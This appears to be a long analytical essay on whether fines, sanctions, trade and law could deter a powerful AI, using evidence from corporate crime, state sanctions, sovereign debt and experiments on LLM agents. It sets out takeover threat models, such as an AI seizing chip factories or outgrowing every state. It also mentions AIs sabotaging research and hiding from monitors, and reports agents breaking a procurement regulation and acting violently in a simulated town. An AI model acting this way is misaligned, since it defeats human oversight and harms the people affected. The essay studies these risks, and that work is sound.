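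Gallo and colleagues also measured how executives talked about ethics and compliance when answering investors' questions. This improved while the monitor was there, and this improvement also faded afterward. So monitors reduced misconduct, but there is little sign that the companies came to care more about obeying the law. Monitors cost about 2% of a company's net income, and companies that had them became less innovative, as measured by their patents.

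### Fines as a cost of doing business

*Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) cites an estimate that only a third of frauds by large listed companies are ever detected. If so, by Becker's condition, deterring a fraud worth $100 million requires a fine of more than $300 million. The paper also cites research by Atkinson suggesting that the largest violations of America's Clean Air Act are profitable even after the fines.

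Admati and colleagues show that a company can undo a personal penalty on its managers by changing how it pays them. Such penalties should otherwise help, since managers make a company's decisions but shareholders pay its fines. Suppose a manager owns 1% of a company that could make $100 million from a fraud. Her share is $1 million, so an average personal fine of $2 million deters her. If the company raises her stake to 3%, her share becomes $3 million and the fraud is worthwhile for her again. The company could also insure her against the fine.

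Prison is harder to insure against than financial penalties, but prosecutors seldom secure prison sentences in corporate cases. *Corporate Crime and Punishment* (Lund and Sarin, 2021) cites the legal scholar Brandon Garrett's finding that only 34% of settlements with companies between 2001 and 2014 came with charges against individuals. Of the 414 people charged, about 31% went to prison. With so few cases, we know little about how well personal liability would work if prosecutors used it routinely.

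Prosecutors also reduce fines for companies that cooperate. *DPA Discounts* (Haugh and McCartney, 2024) found consistent discounts in more than ten years of foreign bribery settlements. Such discounts can make a crime profitable. Suppose a fraud earns $100 million and carries a one-in-three chance of a $400 million fine. The expected fine is about $133 million, which is more than the fraud earns. But if companies that report themselves get 80% off, a company can commit the fraud, confess, pay $80 million and keep $20 million.

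Offering leniency to companies that confess ends some crimes that would otherwise go on for years. But Admati and her co-authors explain in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Perverse Effect of Corporate Leniency Programs* (2026) that companies may do more harm before they confess than they would have done without the offer. They prefer compulsory monitoring and rewards for whistleblowers, which increase detection without making the crime more profitable.

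### Do penalties weaken with size?

Lund and Sarin counted 272 public companies that US prosecutors took action against between 2001 and 2018. Of these, 51 offended more than once. The repeat offenders paid larger fines on average ($256 million, compared with $122 million for one-time offenders), but they were far larger companies. Their fines came to 0.22% of their assets, compared with 16.84% for one-time offenders.

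This suggests that fines are too small to deter large companies, but there are other possible explanations. A bank with 200,000 employees has many more chances to break the law than a firm with 200. Also, to deter a company, a fine has to exceed what the company gained from the crime, and a fine of 0.22% of a huge company's assets might do that. Lund and Sarin accept that smaller companies may have committed larger crimes relative to their size, though they think this is unlikely.

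The type of settlement may matter too, but the evidence is mixed. Shirley (2023) found that companies that settled through deferred prosecution were less likely than companies that pleaded guilty to commit further crimes that the Justice Department punished, but more likely to break regulations.

Large companies are probably harder to punish than small ones. They can afford to fight a case for longer than a regulator can, and they can lobby for weaker laws. Officials also worry about the employees, customers and lenders who would suffer if a large company failed. Atkinson points out in ProMarket that companies can exploit this worry by borrowing more, which makes a large fine more dangerous to these groups and so less likely to be imposed.

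The heaviest penalty is to stop a company from doing business. In 2002, a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice in the Enron scandal. The firm, which had about 85,000 employees worldwide, gave up auditing public companies and soon collapsed. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

Prosecutors have been wary of repeating this. HSBC admitted in 2012 that it had helped South American drug cartels launder money. It paid a then-record $1.9 billion, but prosecutors agreed to defer criminal charges. By 2019, HSBC had made two more such agreements, over currency fraud and tax evasion. The US attorney general, Eric Holder, told the Senate in 2013 that the size of some banks made it difficult to prosecute them.

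Greater size therefore seems able to either strengthen or weaken deterrence. A very small company has little for a court to take, and a somewhat larger one is easier to deter because it has more to lose. A very large company has even more to lose, but the government may be afraid to impose a penalty that large.

### What could an AI developer lose?

AI developers could be too poor to pay for a catastrophe and too important to punish at the same time. The fines they face are also small. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing reported in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026). At that rate, it would earn the maximum fines under three recent laws in the following times:

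| Law | Maximum fine | Time to earn it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
| New York's RAISE Act | $3 million for a repeat violation | 23 minutes |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | 3% of the previous year's worldwide revenue (or €15 million, if higher) | 11 days, if revenue is steady |

The EU fine is by far the largest, and it rises to 7% for uses of AI that the law bans. But it is based on the previous year's revenue, so when a company grows quickly, the fine is a smaller share of its current revenue. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. If it had earned that much in every quarter of 2025, the 3% limit would be $168 million, which it now earns in less than a day.

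Whether these fines deter a company depends on how they compare with its gain from breaking the law. Suppose that skipping a required safety step lets Anthropic release a model one day earlier, and that the model raises its revenue by 10%. Anthropic would gain about $18 million from the extra day, so a $1 million fine wouldn't deter it even if it were certain to be caught. Lawsuits and lost customers could cost it much more than the fine, but only if people found out.

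The New York law also shows that lobbying can reduce fines. The state legislature voted for fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. After technology companies objected, the governor negotiated these limits down to $1 million and $3 million.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, is investigating whether AI companies have treated consumers unfairly or deceived them. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) reports that the agency has demanded documents from both companies. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind, but it can impose an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking such an order, about 9% of its previous year's revenue, yet its share price rose when the news came out.

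An order can also require a company to change its products, which might matter more than a fine. Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026) reports that Anthropic has warned that the FTC's investigation might lead to changes in how the company designs its models.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he wants the government to be able to block risky training and wants independent evaluators inside AI companies. Blocking a training run is prevention, because the company can't pay a fine and go ahead anyway. The evidence on corporate monitors gives some support for using evaluators, as long as they stay in place.

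### Collateral for a catastrophe

Penalties have to be much larger if developers are racing each other. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all the intellectual work people can. The winner takes the whole prize, but if the AGI is misaligned, both players suffer the same disaster.

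Suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, and there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which each player would lose 200. A player that deploys first expects 50 − 100 − 10 = −60. A player that waits while its rival deploys expects −100, since it faces the same risk of disaster and has no chance of the prize. So both rush to deploy, even though each expects a loss. A worse disaster wouldn't stop them, because it would reduce both payoffs by the same amount.

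Tan proposes requiring whoever deploys first to put up collateral, which it loses if the AGI turns out to be unsafe. In the example, collateral of more than 80 would make the players wait, but a larger prize would tempt them to deploy again. Deployment is worth the risk to the two players together only if the prize is above 420. To deter every deployment below that level, the collateral has to be 400, twice what each player would lose in the disaster, so that the winner takes account of its rival's loss as well as its own.

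Tan accepts that nobody could post collateral worth twice the cost of a global catastrophe. He thinks collateral would be more useful against disasters people would survive, and that even a smaller amount would make players more cautious. Sharing the prize would also help. In the example, promising the loser about 48% of it would have the same effect as the full collateral.

The formula assumes that the player loses its collateral only if the AGI is unsafe, but Tan also suggests taking it from anyone who deploys without a safety certificate, whatever happens afterwards. The penalty would then be certain instead of 50% likely, so collateral of 200 would be enough in the example, though that is still as much as the disaster would cost one player. The collateral would also be much easier to collect, because a court could take it before any disaster happened.

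The model's most pessimistic result depends on the assumption that if one player waits, the other will deploy something just as dangerous. If one player's waiting made the other more likely to wait too, the prospect of a worse disaster would give both a stronger reason to wait.

### Companies are made of people

Penalties on companies work partly through the people inside them. A director can go to prison, an engineer can refuse to falsify a safety test, and an accountant with a guilty conscience can call the regulator. Carlsmith's warning against using law-abiding people to predict how AIs will behave therefore also applies to using companies. The measured effects of punishing companies are mostly small, even though the people in them have consciences.

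An AI also has no body to lock up. People could delete it or cut off its computing power, but other copies might keep running.

A company that replaced its staff with AIs could also lose the restraint that comes from employees' consciences. In the model by Admati and colleagues, managers who serve shareholders more faithfully do more harm when crime is profitable. An AI that did whatever its owner wanted would be the most faithful manager possible, well aligned with the owner but not with anyone the owner was willing to harm.

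Their argument about leniency also applies to the deals with misaligned AIs described earlier, in which people pay an AI to admit that it has sabotaged their research. A permanent policy of paying for confessions would make sabotage more attractive, because AIs would come to expect the payment. A single unexpected offer avoids this problem.

AIs could be easier to police than companies, though, because a developer can record everything an AI does on the developer's computers and test thousands of copies in staged situations. No regulator can do this to a company's employees. This could make detection much more likely, as inspections do for companies. But companies returned to their old habits when the monitors left, so people would have to keep watching an AI for as long as it ran, even as it got better at hiding what it did.

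## Does the threat of economic loss restrain states?

No court can fine a large country or close it down, as it could a company. If a large country invades its neighbour, other countries can stop trading with it, seize its foreign assets or fight it. The behaviour of states can therefore show whether economic loss deters an agent that nobody can arrest, and a very capable AI might be such an agent.

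### How often do sanctions work?

Sanctions are limits on trade or finance that governments use to make another government change its behaviour. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) scored 174 cases from 1 to 4 for how fully the target met the demands, and from 1 to 4 for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and called 9 or more a success, so a case could count as a success even if the target gave way only partly and something else helped.

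By this standard about a third of sanctions worked, but the rate depended on what the target had to give up:

| Aim of the sanctions | Cases | Successes | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A modest change of policy | 43 | 22 | 51% |
| A change of regime, or democracy | 80 | 25 | 31% |
| Weakening the target's military | 29 | 9 | 31% |
| Another major change of policy | 33 | 10 | 30% |
| Stopping a military adventure | 19 | 4 | 21% |

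(The cases add up to more than 174 because some had several aims or phases.) Becker's condition would predict roughly this. A government that wants something badly has a larger gain from violation, B, so the same sanctions are less likely to outweigh it.

Economic pressure can stop a war. When Britain invaded Egypt in 1956 to regain control of the Suez Canal, investors sold pounds and Britain began to run out of dollars. The United States opposed emergency help from the International Monetary Fund until Britain agreed to withdraw. Britain gave way because it needed the dollars soon and had nowhere else to get them.

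The political scientist Robert Pape thought most of the successes in an earlier edition of the study were wrongly classified. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Sanctions Dud*, that edition listed 40 successes in 115 cases between 1914 and 1990. Pape accepted five, or about 4% of all the cases. He attributed 18 of the others to force, including the Allied blockade of Germany in the First World War. Of the rest, he found that eight were cases where the target never gave in, six were ordinary trade disputes, and three were impossible to judge.

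Kimberly Ann Elliott, who co-wrote the study, objected that she and her colleagues had asked whether sanctions contributed to a result, often alongside force. Pape, who defended his count in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*, asked whether sanctions could achieve the result without force. Both questions are reasonable, but Pape's is closer to the question of whether economic deterrence can substitute for alignment, and his answer is much less encouraging.

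### Threats that nobody has to carry out

Both counts include a few cases where a threat was enough, but they consist mostly of sanctions that governments imposed, which can make economic pressure look less effective than it is. Suppose governments threaten sanctions in 100 disputes, and the target gives in at once in 40 of them. The governments impose sanctions in the other 60, and another 20 targets give in. The success rate is 33% for the imposed sanctions alone, but 60% when the threats are included.

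Daniel Drezner's *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003) examined American disputes over trade, labour and environmental standards and found that threats tended to win larger concessions than sanctions that went into force. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* describes a dataset of 1,412 cases of threatened or imposed sanctions. The New York Times (2022) reported on another large database, which covers only imposed sanctions. The database's compilers judged that about 35% of the stated goals were fully achieved and about half at least partly achieved.

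Success rates for imposed sanctions also mostly measure attempts to make a government reverse something it has done, which is probably harder than stopping it from starting. On the other hand, many of the threats in these datasets concern issues such as import quotas, and their success is weak evidence that threats would deter a government planning a war.

Some sanctions are also meant mainly for an audience at home. An essay in Cato Unbound cites Ronald Reagan's symbolic sanctions after Soviet fighters shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. Informed officials didn't expect such measures to change the target's policies, so their failure isn't good evidence against sanctions that are meant to do so.

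### Russia's frozen reserves

After Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments froze about €300 billion of Russian state assets, according to The Brussels Times' *Interest earnings on frozen Russian assets decreased last year*. This was roughly half of the Russian central bank's reserves. The threat of economic loss did not prevent the invasion, and the freeze did not end it.

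The case is a poor test of whether such a stake can prevent a war, because Western governments hadn't clearly threatened to freeze the reserves. A month after the freeze, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that nobody predicting the sanctions could have imagined it. If Russian leaders thought there was a 10% chance of losing the €300 billion, their expected loss was only €30 billion. They had also moved well over a third of Russia's reserves into gold and Chinese yuan, which Western governments couldn't freeze.

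The freeze on Russia's reserves is a better test of whether losing a stake can make a state stop. Frozen money gives Russia a reason to make peace only if it expects to get the money back. Russia has good reason to doubt that it will, and may already regard the reserves as lost. The EU used to have to renew the freeze every six months, but in December 2025 it made the freeze indefinite. The Brussels Times' *EU proposes €45b funding boost for Ukraine amidst €70b shortfall in 2027* (2026) describes a proposed loan that Ukraine would repay only after receiving reparations from Russia.

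Russia also kept much of its trade. It sold more oil to China and India, and high energy prices helped it earn a record current account surplus of more than $220 billion in 2022. In the terms used earlier, it lost a very large L but much less of V.

In late November 2026, the war was still going on and the money remained frozen. Most of it sits at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks and governments. ABC News' *EU proposes fresh $49 billion loan for Ukraine as war costs mount* (2026) reports that Euroclear held about €204 billion of it at the end of September. Euroclear has paid the EU about €8 billion from its profits on the assets. A Moscow court ruled in favour of Russia's central bank in May 2026 and Euroclear lost its appeal in July, but the company says in its *Results for the first half year ended 30 June 2026* (2026) that it doesn't recognise the court's jurisdiction.

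Governments still disagree about what to do with the frozen Russian assets. The Insider's *EU renews work on plan to use frozen €200 billion* (2026) reported in September that the European Commission was considering moving them into a separate entity. In October, the United States proposed putting some of them into an arrangement it would manage, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Washington wants Europe to unblock frozen Russian assets* (2026). The Commission then suggested borrowing another €45 billion for Ukraine instead. EU leaders couldn't agree on that either at their November summit, and ABC News' *A Ukraine loan is in limbo after EU budget talks stall* (2026) says they planned to try again three weeks later.

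Europe's hesitation to use Russian assets is some of the best evidence for Guive Assadi's argument that robbing one owner frightens the rest. The Brussels Times' *EU: No visible appetite to reopen Russian assets issue* (2026) explains that Belgium fought against using them because it feared "disproportionate financial consequences" and thought other countries wouldn't share the risk. The Russian money is less than half a percent of the more than €45 trillion that Euroclear holds for its clients. But unlike a defenceless owner, Russia has nuclear weapons and can seize Western companies' property in Russia.

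### Why do countries repay their debts?

A country can refuse to repay foreign lenders, who can seldom seize much of what it owns. Most countries do repay, and the traditional explanation is that a country that defaults won't be able to borrow the next time it has a bad year. In Salib and Goldstein's repeated game, an agent likewise behaves well today to keep V, the value of future dealings.

Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff's *Sovereign Debt: Is to Forgive to Forget?* (1989) argues that the threat of losing future loans isn't enough to make a country repay if it can invest its money elsewhere after defaulting. Suppose a country borrows in bad years and repays in good ones, at 5% interest, and lenders will never let it owe more than $100 billion. It has reached this limit, and $5 billion of interest is due.

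1. The country refuses to pay, and spends the $5 billion at home.
2. In later years when it would have paid its lenders, it takes the same sum, spends $5 billion of it and puts the rest in a foreign bank at 5% interest.
3. In years when it would have borrowed, it withdraws that amount from the bank, plus another $5 billion to spend.

| Year | If it keeps borrowing | Debt at end of year | If it defaults | Savings at end of year |
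| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Pays $5 billion | $100 billion | Spends an extra $5 billion | 0 |
| 2 (good) | Pays $45 billion | $60 billion | Saves $40 billion, spends an extra $5 billion | $40 billion |
| 3 (bad) | Borrows $37 billion | $100 billion | Withdraws $42 billion, including an extra $5 billion | 0 |

The savings never run out, because they always equal the difference between $100 billion and what the country would have owed. So the country is as well protected against bad years as before and has $5 billion more to spend every year.

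Lenders can work this out too, so they won't let the country owe $100 billion. If they set the limit at $50 billion, the country will default when its debt reaches that amount, and the same is true of any limit above zero. The threat of refusing future loans therefore can't support any lending by itself. Bulow and Rogoff extend the proof to countries with unpredictable incomes, which would need to buy insurance as well as save. For a growing country, the relevant limit is on debt relative to the value of its future income.

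The argument depends on how well the country could get through a bad year without borrowing. If it can save, being cut off from lenders is a smaller loss. Likewise, V for an AI should include only the part of its trade with people that it couldn't replace. For example, an AI that pays people to maintain its servers could spend its profits from peaceful trade on repair robots that would make that trade unnecessary.

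But countries do borrow, so the traditional explanation must be incomplete. Bulow and Rogoff thought that lenders could impose more direct penalties, such as interfering with a defaulter's trade. Andrew Rose (2005) found that after a country renegotiated its debts, its trade with its creditors was about 8% lower a year for around 15 years. After Argentina's default in 2001, one hedge fund persuaded a court in Ghana to detain an Argentine navy ship. An American court order eventually worked better, because it stopped Argentina from paying its other bondholders unless it also paid the hedge funds. Argentina settled with them for billions of dollars in 2016.

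Defaulting is also much less attractive if other countries would seize the defaulter's savings on the lenders' behalf, or steal them. Fear of this may have made some governments trust foreign banks less since 2022. An AI might not need a bank, though, if it could save by building computers and power stations that it controlled.

### Does trade keep the peace?

The political scientists John Oneal and Bruce Russett compared pairs of countries year by year from the 1880s to 1992 to see which pairs got into militarised disputes, in which at least one side threatened, displayed or used force. They measured trade within each pair as a share of each country's economy and used the smaller share, because they expected the less dependent country to be less restrained. If the trade was worth 20% of one economy and 1% of the other, the pair's score was 1%.

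*Triangulating Peace* (2001) found that a pair of countries whose trade interdependence score was one standard deviation higher had about a 43% lower risk of a dispute, after controlling for factors such as distance, alliances, democracy and military power. This would be a large effect if trade caused it. But companies also avoid trading with countries that they expect their own country to fight. Keshk, Pollins and Reuveny (2004) modelled the effects of trade and conflict on each other and found that conflict reduced trade, while trade did not clearly reduce conflict. Katherine Barbieri (1996) used a different measure of trade ties for 1870 to 1938 and found that countries with very extensive ties were more likely to have disputes.

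*Make Trade Not War?* (Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, 2008) may explain part of the disagreement. In data from 1950 to 2000, two countries were less likely to fight if they traded a lot with each other, but more likely if they traded a lot with the rest of the world. A country that trades with many others loses less by fighting any one of them. As with sovereign debt, the strength of the deterrent depends on how well an agent can do without a particular partner.

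The best experimental evidence comes from Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo's *Valuing Peace* (2019). Before Israel's 2015 election, they gave financial assets, such as Israeli or Palestinian shares, to randomly chosen participants in a study of about 1,300 Israeli voters and encouraged them to trade for up to seven weeks. Receiving assets made people roughly 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to vote for left-wing parties, which were more supportive of the peace process.

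The assets were worth only about $50 to $100, and one vote could hardly affect their price, so the voters weren't deterred by what they personally stood to lose. Trading changed what they believed and wanted. Jha and Shayo found that it made people more aware of the economic costs of conflict and less opposed to concessions. This is encouraging for peace between people, but an AI that already understood the costs of conflict would learn little from owning shares.

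Trade didn't prevent war in 1914. Britain was Germany's largest export market, and Norman Angell had argued in *The Great Illusion* that even the winner of a European war would gain nothing economically. He was probably right, but the countries fought anyway. Erik Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu (2012) defend the case for trade by pointing out that the crisis began among countries with weaker economic ties, such as Austria-Hungary and Serbia, and that alliances then pulled in the others. But if trade deters countries only from starting a war, it is little help once another country has started one. German leaders also feared that Russia would soon be too strong to fight, which is another example of the problem of shifting power.

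### When only one side depends on the other

Oneal and Russett also found that disputes were less likely when one country was much stronger than the other. This is not necessarily reassuring, because a weak country may avoid a dispute by giving the strong one what it wants, which would count as peace in their data.

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman studied how Nazi Germany used trade with smaller countries. In 1938, Germany took 59% of Bulgaria's exports and supplied 52% of its imports, but Bulgaria accounted for only 1% to 2% of Germany's trade. Both countries gained from the trade, but Germany could end it at almost no cost to itself, and the threat of doing so gave it power over Bulgaria. Bulgaria joined the war on Germany's side in 1941.

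The more dependent side may also decide to fight. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States until the summer of 1941, when the American government froze Japanese assets and cut off the oil. Japan had a large navy, about two years of reserves, and oil fields within reach in the Dutch East Indies. Its leaders chose to seize the oil fields, and attacked Pearl Harbor to keep the American fleet from interfering. Similarly, a threat to cut off an AI's supply of chips could lead the AI to seize the factories if it thought it could capture them before it ran out.

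The effects of trade are hard to separate from those of military power because the same countries often have both. Relations between Russia and the West since 2022 offer a rough way to do so. Trade has fallen by far more than half, but Russia and NATO have still avoided fighting directly. Nuclear weapons are the obvious reason. In Mohseni's terms, the damage each side can do (γ) seems enough to prevent a war even when very little trade is left to lose.

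### An agent that could outgrow every state

Punishing a powerful AI economically would require many governments to cooperate, as sanctions do, and each would have a reason to let the others bear the cost. Belgium could veto the use of Russia's reserves, and the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia declined to take part in the EU's previous loan to Ukraine. An AI could offer new medicines or weapons to any country that broke a boycott, and it might need only one such country to get chips and energy.

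A government has to keep paying its soldiers and satisfying its supporters, and sanctions can work by making those people unhappy. An AI whose copies all share its goals wouldn't have a public that might turn against it.

Other states can also ally against one that is becoming too strong, and so far no state has grown strong enough to defeat all the others. The United States may have come closest. After the Second World War it made roughly half the world's manufactured goods, and until 1949 it was the only country with nuclear weapons. A few people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, suggested threatening war to make the Soviet Union accept international control of these weapons.

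Americans had some selfish reasons not to launch a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union just after the Second World War. They had few bombs at first, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. They also wanted their soldiers home, and many would have been horrified by an unprovoked nuclear attack. We can't tell how much each reason mattered. An AI that became more powerful than any state would have much less to fear from an enemy army, so its restraint would depend far more on whether it minded killing people.

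## Must an AI understand norms for law to govern it?

An AI would be subject to ordinary law long before it could defeat an army, and ordinary law usually works without force. A restaurant that poisons its guests loses customers, and banks stop lending to a builder who ignores court orders. The legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield argues that law depends on this kind of help from ordinary people, who have to recognise what their community prohibits, expect others to recognise it too, and give something up to punish it. Even a judge's order has no effect unless officials choose to carry it out.

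Hadfield uses the term "normative competence" for the ability to recognise which rules a community enforces, apply them to new cases and respond to sanctions. She thinks penalties alone can't govern AI agents that lack it, because such agents wouldn't know what a penalty was for and wouldn't help to punish others.

### Law without police

Hadfield developed the theory behind this with the political scientist Barry Weingast. In *What is Law?* (2011), they imagine a market with one seller, two buyers and no police. The buyers pay in advance, and the seller can sometimes save money by not delivering what it promised. The only punishment available to the buyers is to refuse to buy from the seller for one round.

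Suppose the price is $100, honest delivery costs the seller $55, and the discount factor is 0.9. Cheating one buyer saves $55. If only that buyer walks away, the seller loses a profit of $45 in the next round, which is worth $40.50 today, so cheating pays. If both buyers walk away, the seller loses $81 and would have done better to deliver. In general, with price P, cost c and discount factor β, deterring the seller takes both buyers when

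β(P − c) < c < 2β(P − c)

The second buyer therefore has to turn down a deal because the seller wronged someone else. Suppose the product is worth $150 to each buyer and the seller has a chance to cheat in one round out of five. If nothing deters the seller, a purchase is worth $20 on average (0.8 × $150 − $100). If boycotts deter it, a purchase is worth $50. In the model, a buyer who doesn't join a boycott shows everyone that they can no longer count on boycotts. So by giving up $20 now, the buyer protects an extra $30 in every later round, together worth $270 today.

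The buyers also have to agree on what counts as cheating. A delivery that comes two days late may ruin one of them and make no difference to the other. Hadfield and Weingast's solution is a shared source of judgments, such as a court, the village elders or a merchants' guild. It only has to let each buyer know what the other will treat as wrong, so it doesn't have to punish anyone. Hadfield and Weingast think this explains why law tends to be general, public and stable. If the judgments only protected the first buyer, for example, the second would have no reason to give up the $20. Medieval Iceland and Gold Rush California apparently had law of this kind with no central body to enforce it.

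### What if one of the buyers is an AI?

Suppose an AI purchasing agent that considers only price and quality replaces the second buyer. It keeps buying after the seller cheats the first buyer, whether or not it notices the cheating. The first buyer can still stop buying, but a lone boycott costs the seller $40.50 and cheating saves $55. So the seller starts cheating, although the AI has broken no law. This is why Hadfield wants AI agents to help with punishment, for example by refusing to deal with firms that flout the law.

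An AI could also understand the rules perfectly and still not join the boycotts that enforce them. If it were so good at checking deliveries that nobody could cheat it, its purchases would be worth $50 with or without boycotts, and joining one would cost it $50 and bring it no benefit. In this model, agents support the law because they need its protection, so normative competence alone wouldn't lead an agent that doesn't need protection to support it.

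Buyers must also be able to recognise a seller that has cheated before. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), which Hadfield co-wrote, describes legal identity as something governments had to invent. China's Qin dynasty imposed surnames so that it could tax people, and ancient Athenians had to register in a village before they could own land or use the courts. AI agents have nothing comparable. One solution would be to register each agent to a person who is legally responsible for what it does. But the law seldom holds people liable for things they couldn't foresee, and an owner who tells an agent to make $1 million can foresee little of what it will do. The agent could instead be a legal person with assets that a court can seize, which is close to what Salib and Goldstein propose.

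*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) discusses setting up registration and identification systems for autonomous agents. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) point out in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* that without such systems, a developer whose "Model A" has a bad record could change 1% of it and release it as "Model A.1".

### Can't it just calculate?

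A natural reply to Hadfield is that an AI doesn't have to understand norms. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes suggested looking at law from the point of view of a bad man who cares only about what the courts will do to him. An AI that looked at law this way would need to know only how likely a penalty is and how large it would be.

Law can govern an AI that doesn't understand norms if the rules are precise. Idowu and colleagues describe an experiment by Chica and colleagues with simple pricing algorithms that had learned to keep prices high without any agreement. The researchers added an automatic penalty whenever a price rose above the market average. As they increased the penalty, the collusion almost disappeared, even though the algorithms had no understanding of competition law. But the penalty applied every time, and it was part of the signal the algorithms learned from. It changed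 their behavior by retraining them, which is different from threatening an AI that has finished training.

Much of the law is also less precise. Courts often decide after an accident whether somebody took reasonable care. Suppose an AI runs a fleet of delivery drones, and a precaution that costs $20,000 a year would lower the yearly chance of a $1 million accident from 5% to 1%. The precaution would prevent an average of $40,000 of harm a year, so a reasonable operator would pay for it. An AI that doesn't will owe damages only if there is an accident and a court finds that it was careless.

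| Chance that a court finds the AI careless | Average yearly damages without the precaution | What a pure calculator does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | $45,000 | Pays for the precaution |
| 50% | $25,000 | Pays for the precaution |
| 30% | $15,000 | Skips it |

To estimate the chance in the first column, the AI has to predict what judges and juries will consider reasonable in a case unlike any they have seen. That requires much of what Hadfield calls normative competence. The reply is right that an agent can obey a rule without caring about it, but an agent that decides whether to obey by calculating the consequences still has to understand what the rule means to other people.

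Vague rules can make an AI more careful even if it obeys the law only to avoid penalties. Such an AI will drive at 50 if that is the speed limit, but if the law requires a "reasonable" speed and it can't tell where a court would draw the line, it will leave a safety margin. The margin shrinks as it gets better at predicting verdicts. An AI that forecast verdicts better than any lawyer would know which accidents were too complicated for a jury to understand, and would skip a $20,000 precaution in those cases, whereas an AI that cared about the harm would pay for it every time.

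### Can present models work out unwritten rules?

*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), which Hadfield co-wrote, tested whether language models can learn a community's rules from how it treats those who break them. A newcomer, the small model Gemma-3 4B, had to answer difficult exam questions. Two other models would share reasoning that improved its answers, but only if it followed a rule it hadn't been told. If it broke the rule, they replied only "No response." The researchers used 48 arbitrary rules that models were unlikely to have seen in training, such as using the made-up word "brimble" in place of "because".

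Seeing the previous ten debates wasn't enough for a model to learn the community's rule, even when the model was the much stronger Claude Sonnet. Models did better when the researchers added a separate step to edit the newcomer's answers to fit the rule, but they also copied habits that nobody enforced. In one test, the community required only a certain symbol, but individual members happened to use a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish", and the model concluded that all four were compulsory.

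Children copy pointless actions too, but less often when copying has a downside for them. To test whether models would also copy less, Wynn and colleagues limited answers to 200 words and gave community members wordy habits, such as writing a sonnet before answering. The models still copied these habits. For Gemma 4 31B, the best model at this task, correct answers and rule-following both fell by more than half.

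An agent with this problem can't calculate properly because it doesn't know which of its actions led to the penalty. But the newcomer was a very small model, and stronger models will probably be better at finding hidden rules. Most laws are also written down, which makes them easier to learn than the word "brimble".

AI agents may also punish the wrong behaviour. In a public goods game, players choose how much to put into a pot that benefits everyone, and in some versions they can then pay to punish each other. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares simulated players with people. The option to punish raised people's contributions in the last round by about 12 tokens, but lowered the AI agents' contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. AI agents that gave more received more punishment. Hadfield and Weingast's theory would predict this failure, since punishment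 can't support a rule unless the players punish the same wrong.

### When a small fine is worse than none

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models choose a company's suppliers. The instructions included a state regulation that required environmentally certified vendors for purchases over $1,000. For an order of toner cartridges, the cheapest certified vendor charged $5,200, while the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800 and delivered sooner.

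When no penalty was mentioned, ten of the twelve models always followed the rule. The researchers then told them that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400. Five models still always complied, four complied a little less often, and the other three complied much less often. In another version, the researchers described certification as optional but audits as likely, with a fine of $7,200.

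| Model | Required, no fine mentioned | Required, small fine | Optional, large fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 96% | 84% | 100% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 68% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 48% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 18% |

Okamoto and colleagues compare the effect of the small fine to the finding of a study of day-care centres, where parents picked up their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine. The parents seem to have treated the fine as a price. Becker's condition offers another explanation. Breaking the rule saves $2,400, so a $2,400 fine can't deter a calculating agent unless the company is certain to pay it. An agent told nothing about a fine might imagine a much larger one.

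Gemini 3 Flash doesn't fit either explanation well, because it mostly chose uncertified vendors even when the expected fine was far more than the saving. Mistral Small's choices look more like the result of weighing the fine against the saving. Because the company would pay the fine, the experiment shows how agents weigh their employer's losses but gives little evidence about whether they would fear losses of their own.

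Agents also broke the rule when a manager authorised an exception or an employee mentioned a deadline. In 96% of more than 6,000 violations, the model cited the rule in its explanation, so it usually wasn't ignorant of the rule. The results cast doubt on the idea that deterrence can simply be added to imperfect alignment. Most of these models obeyed best when nobody mentioned a penalty, and the threat of a small penalty made some of them obey less.

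### A town with one criminal

*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) reports the most direct test so far of how AI agents respond to punishment. The researchers built CoordX World, a simulated town where ten agents work, talk and vote, and can also punch, intimidate or rob each other or burn down buildings. All the agents used the same Grok model, because Grok agents had been the most violent in an earlier simulation. The researchers ran the town 79 times in four studies.

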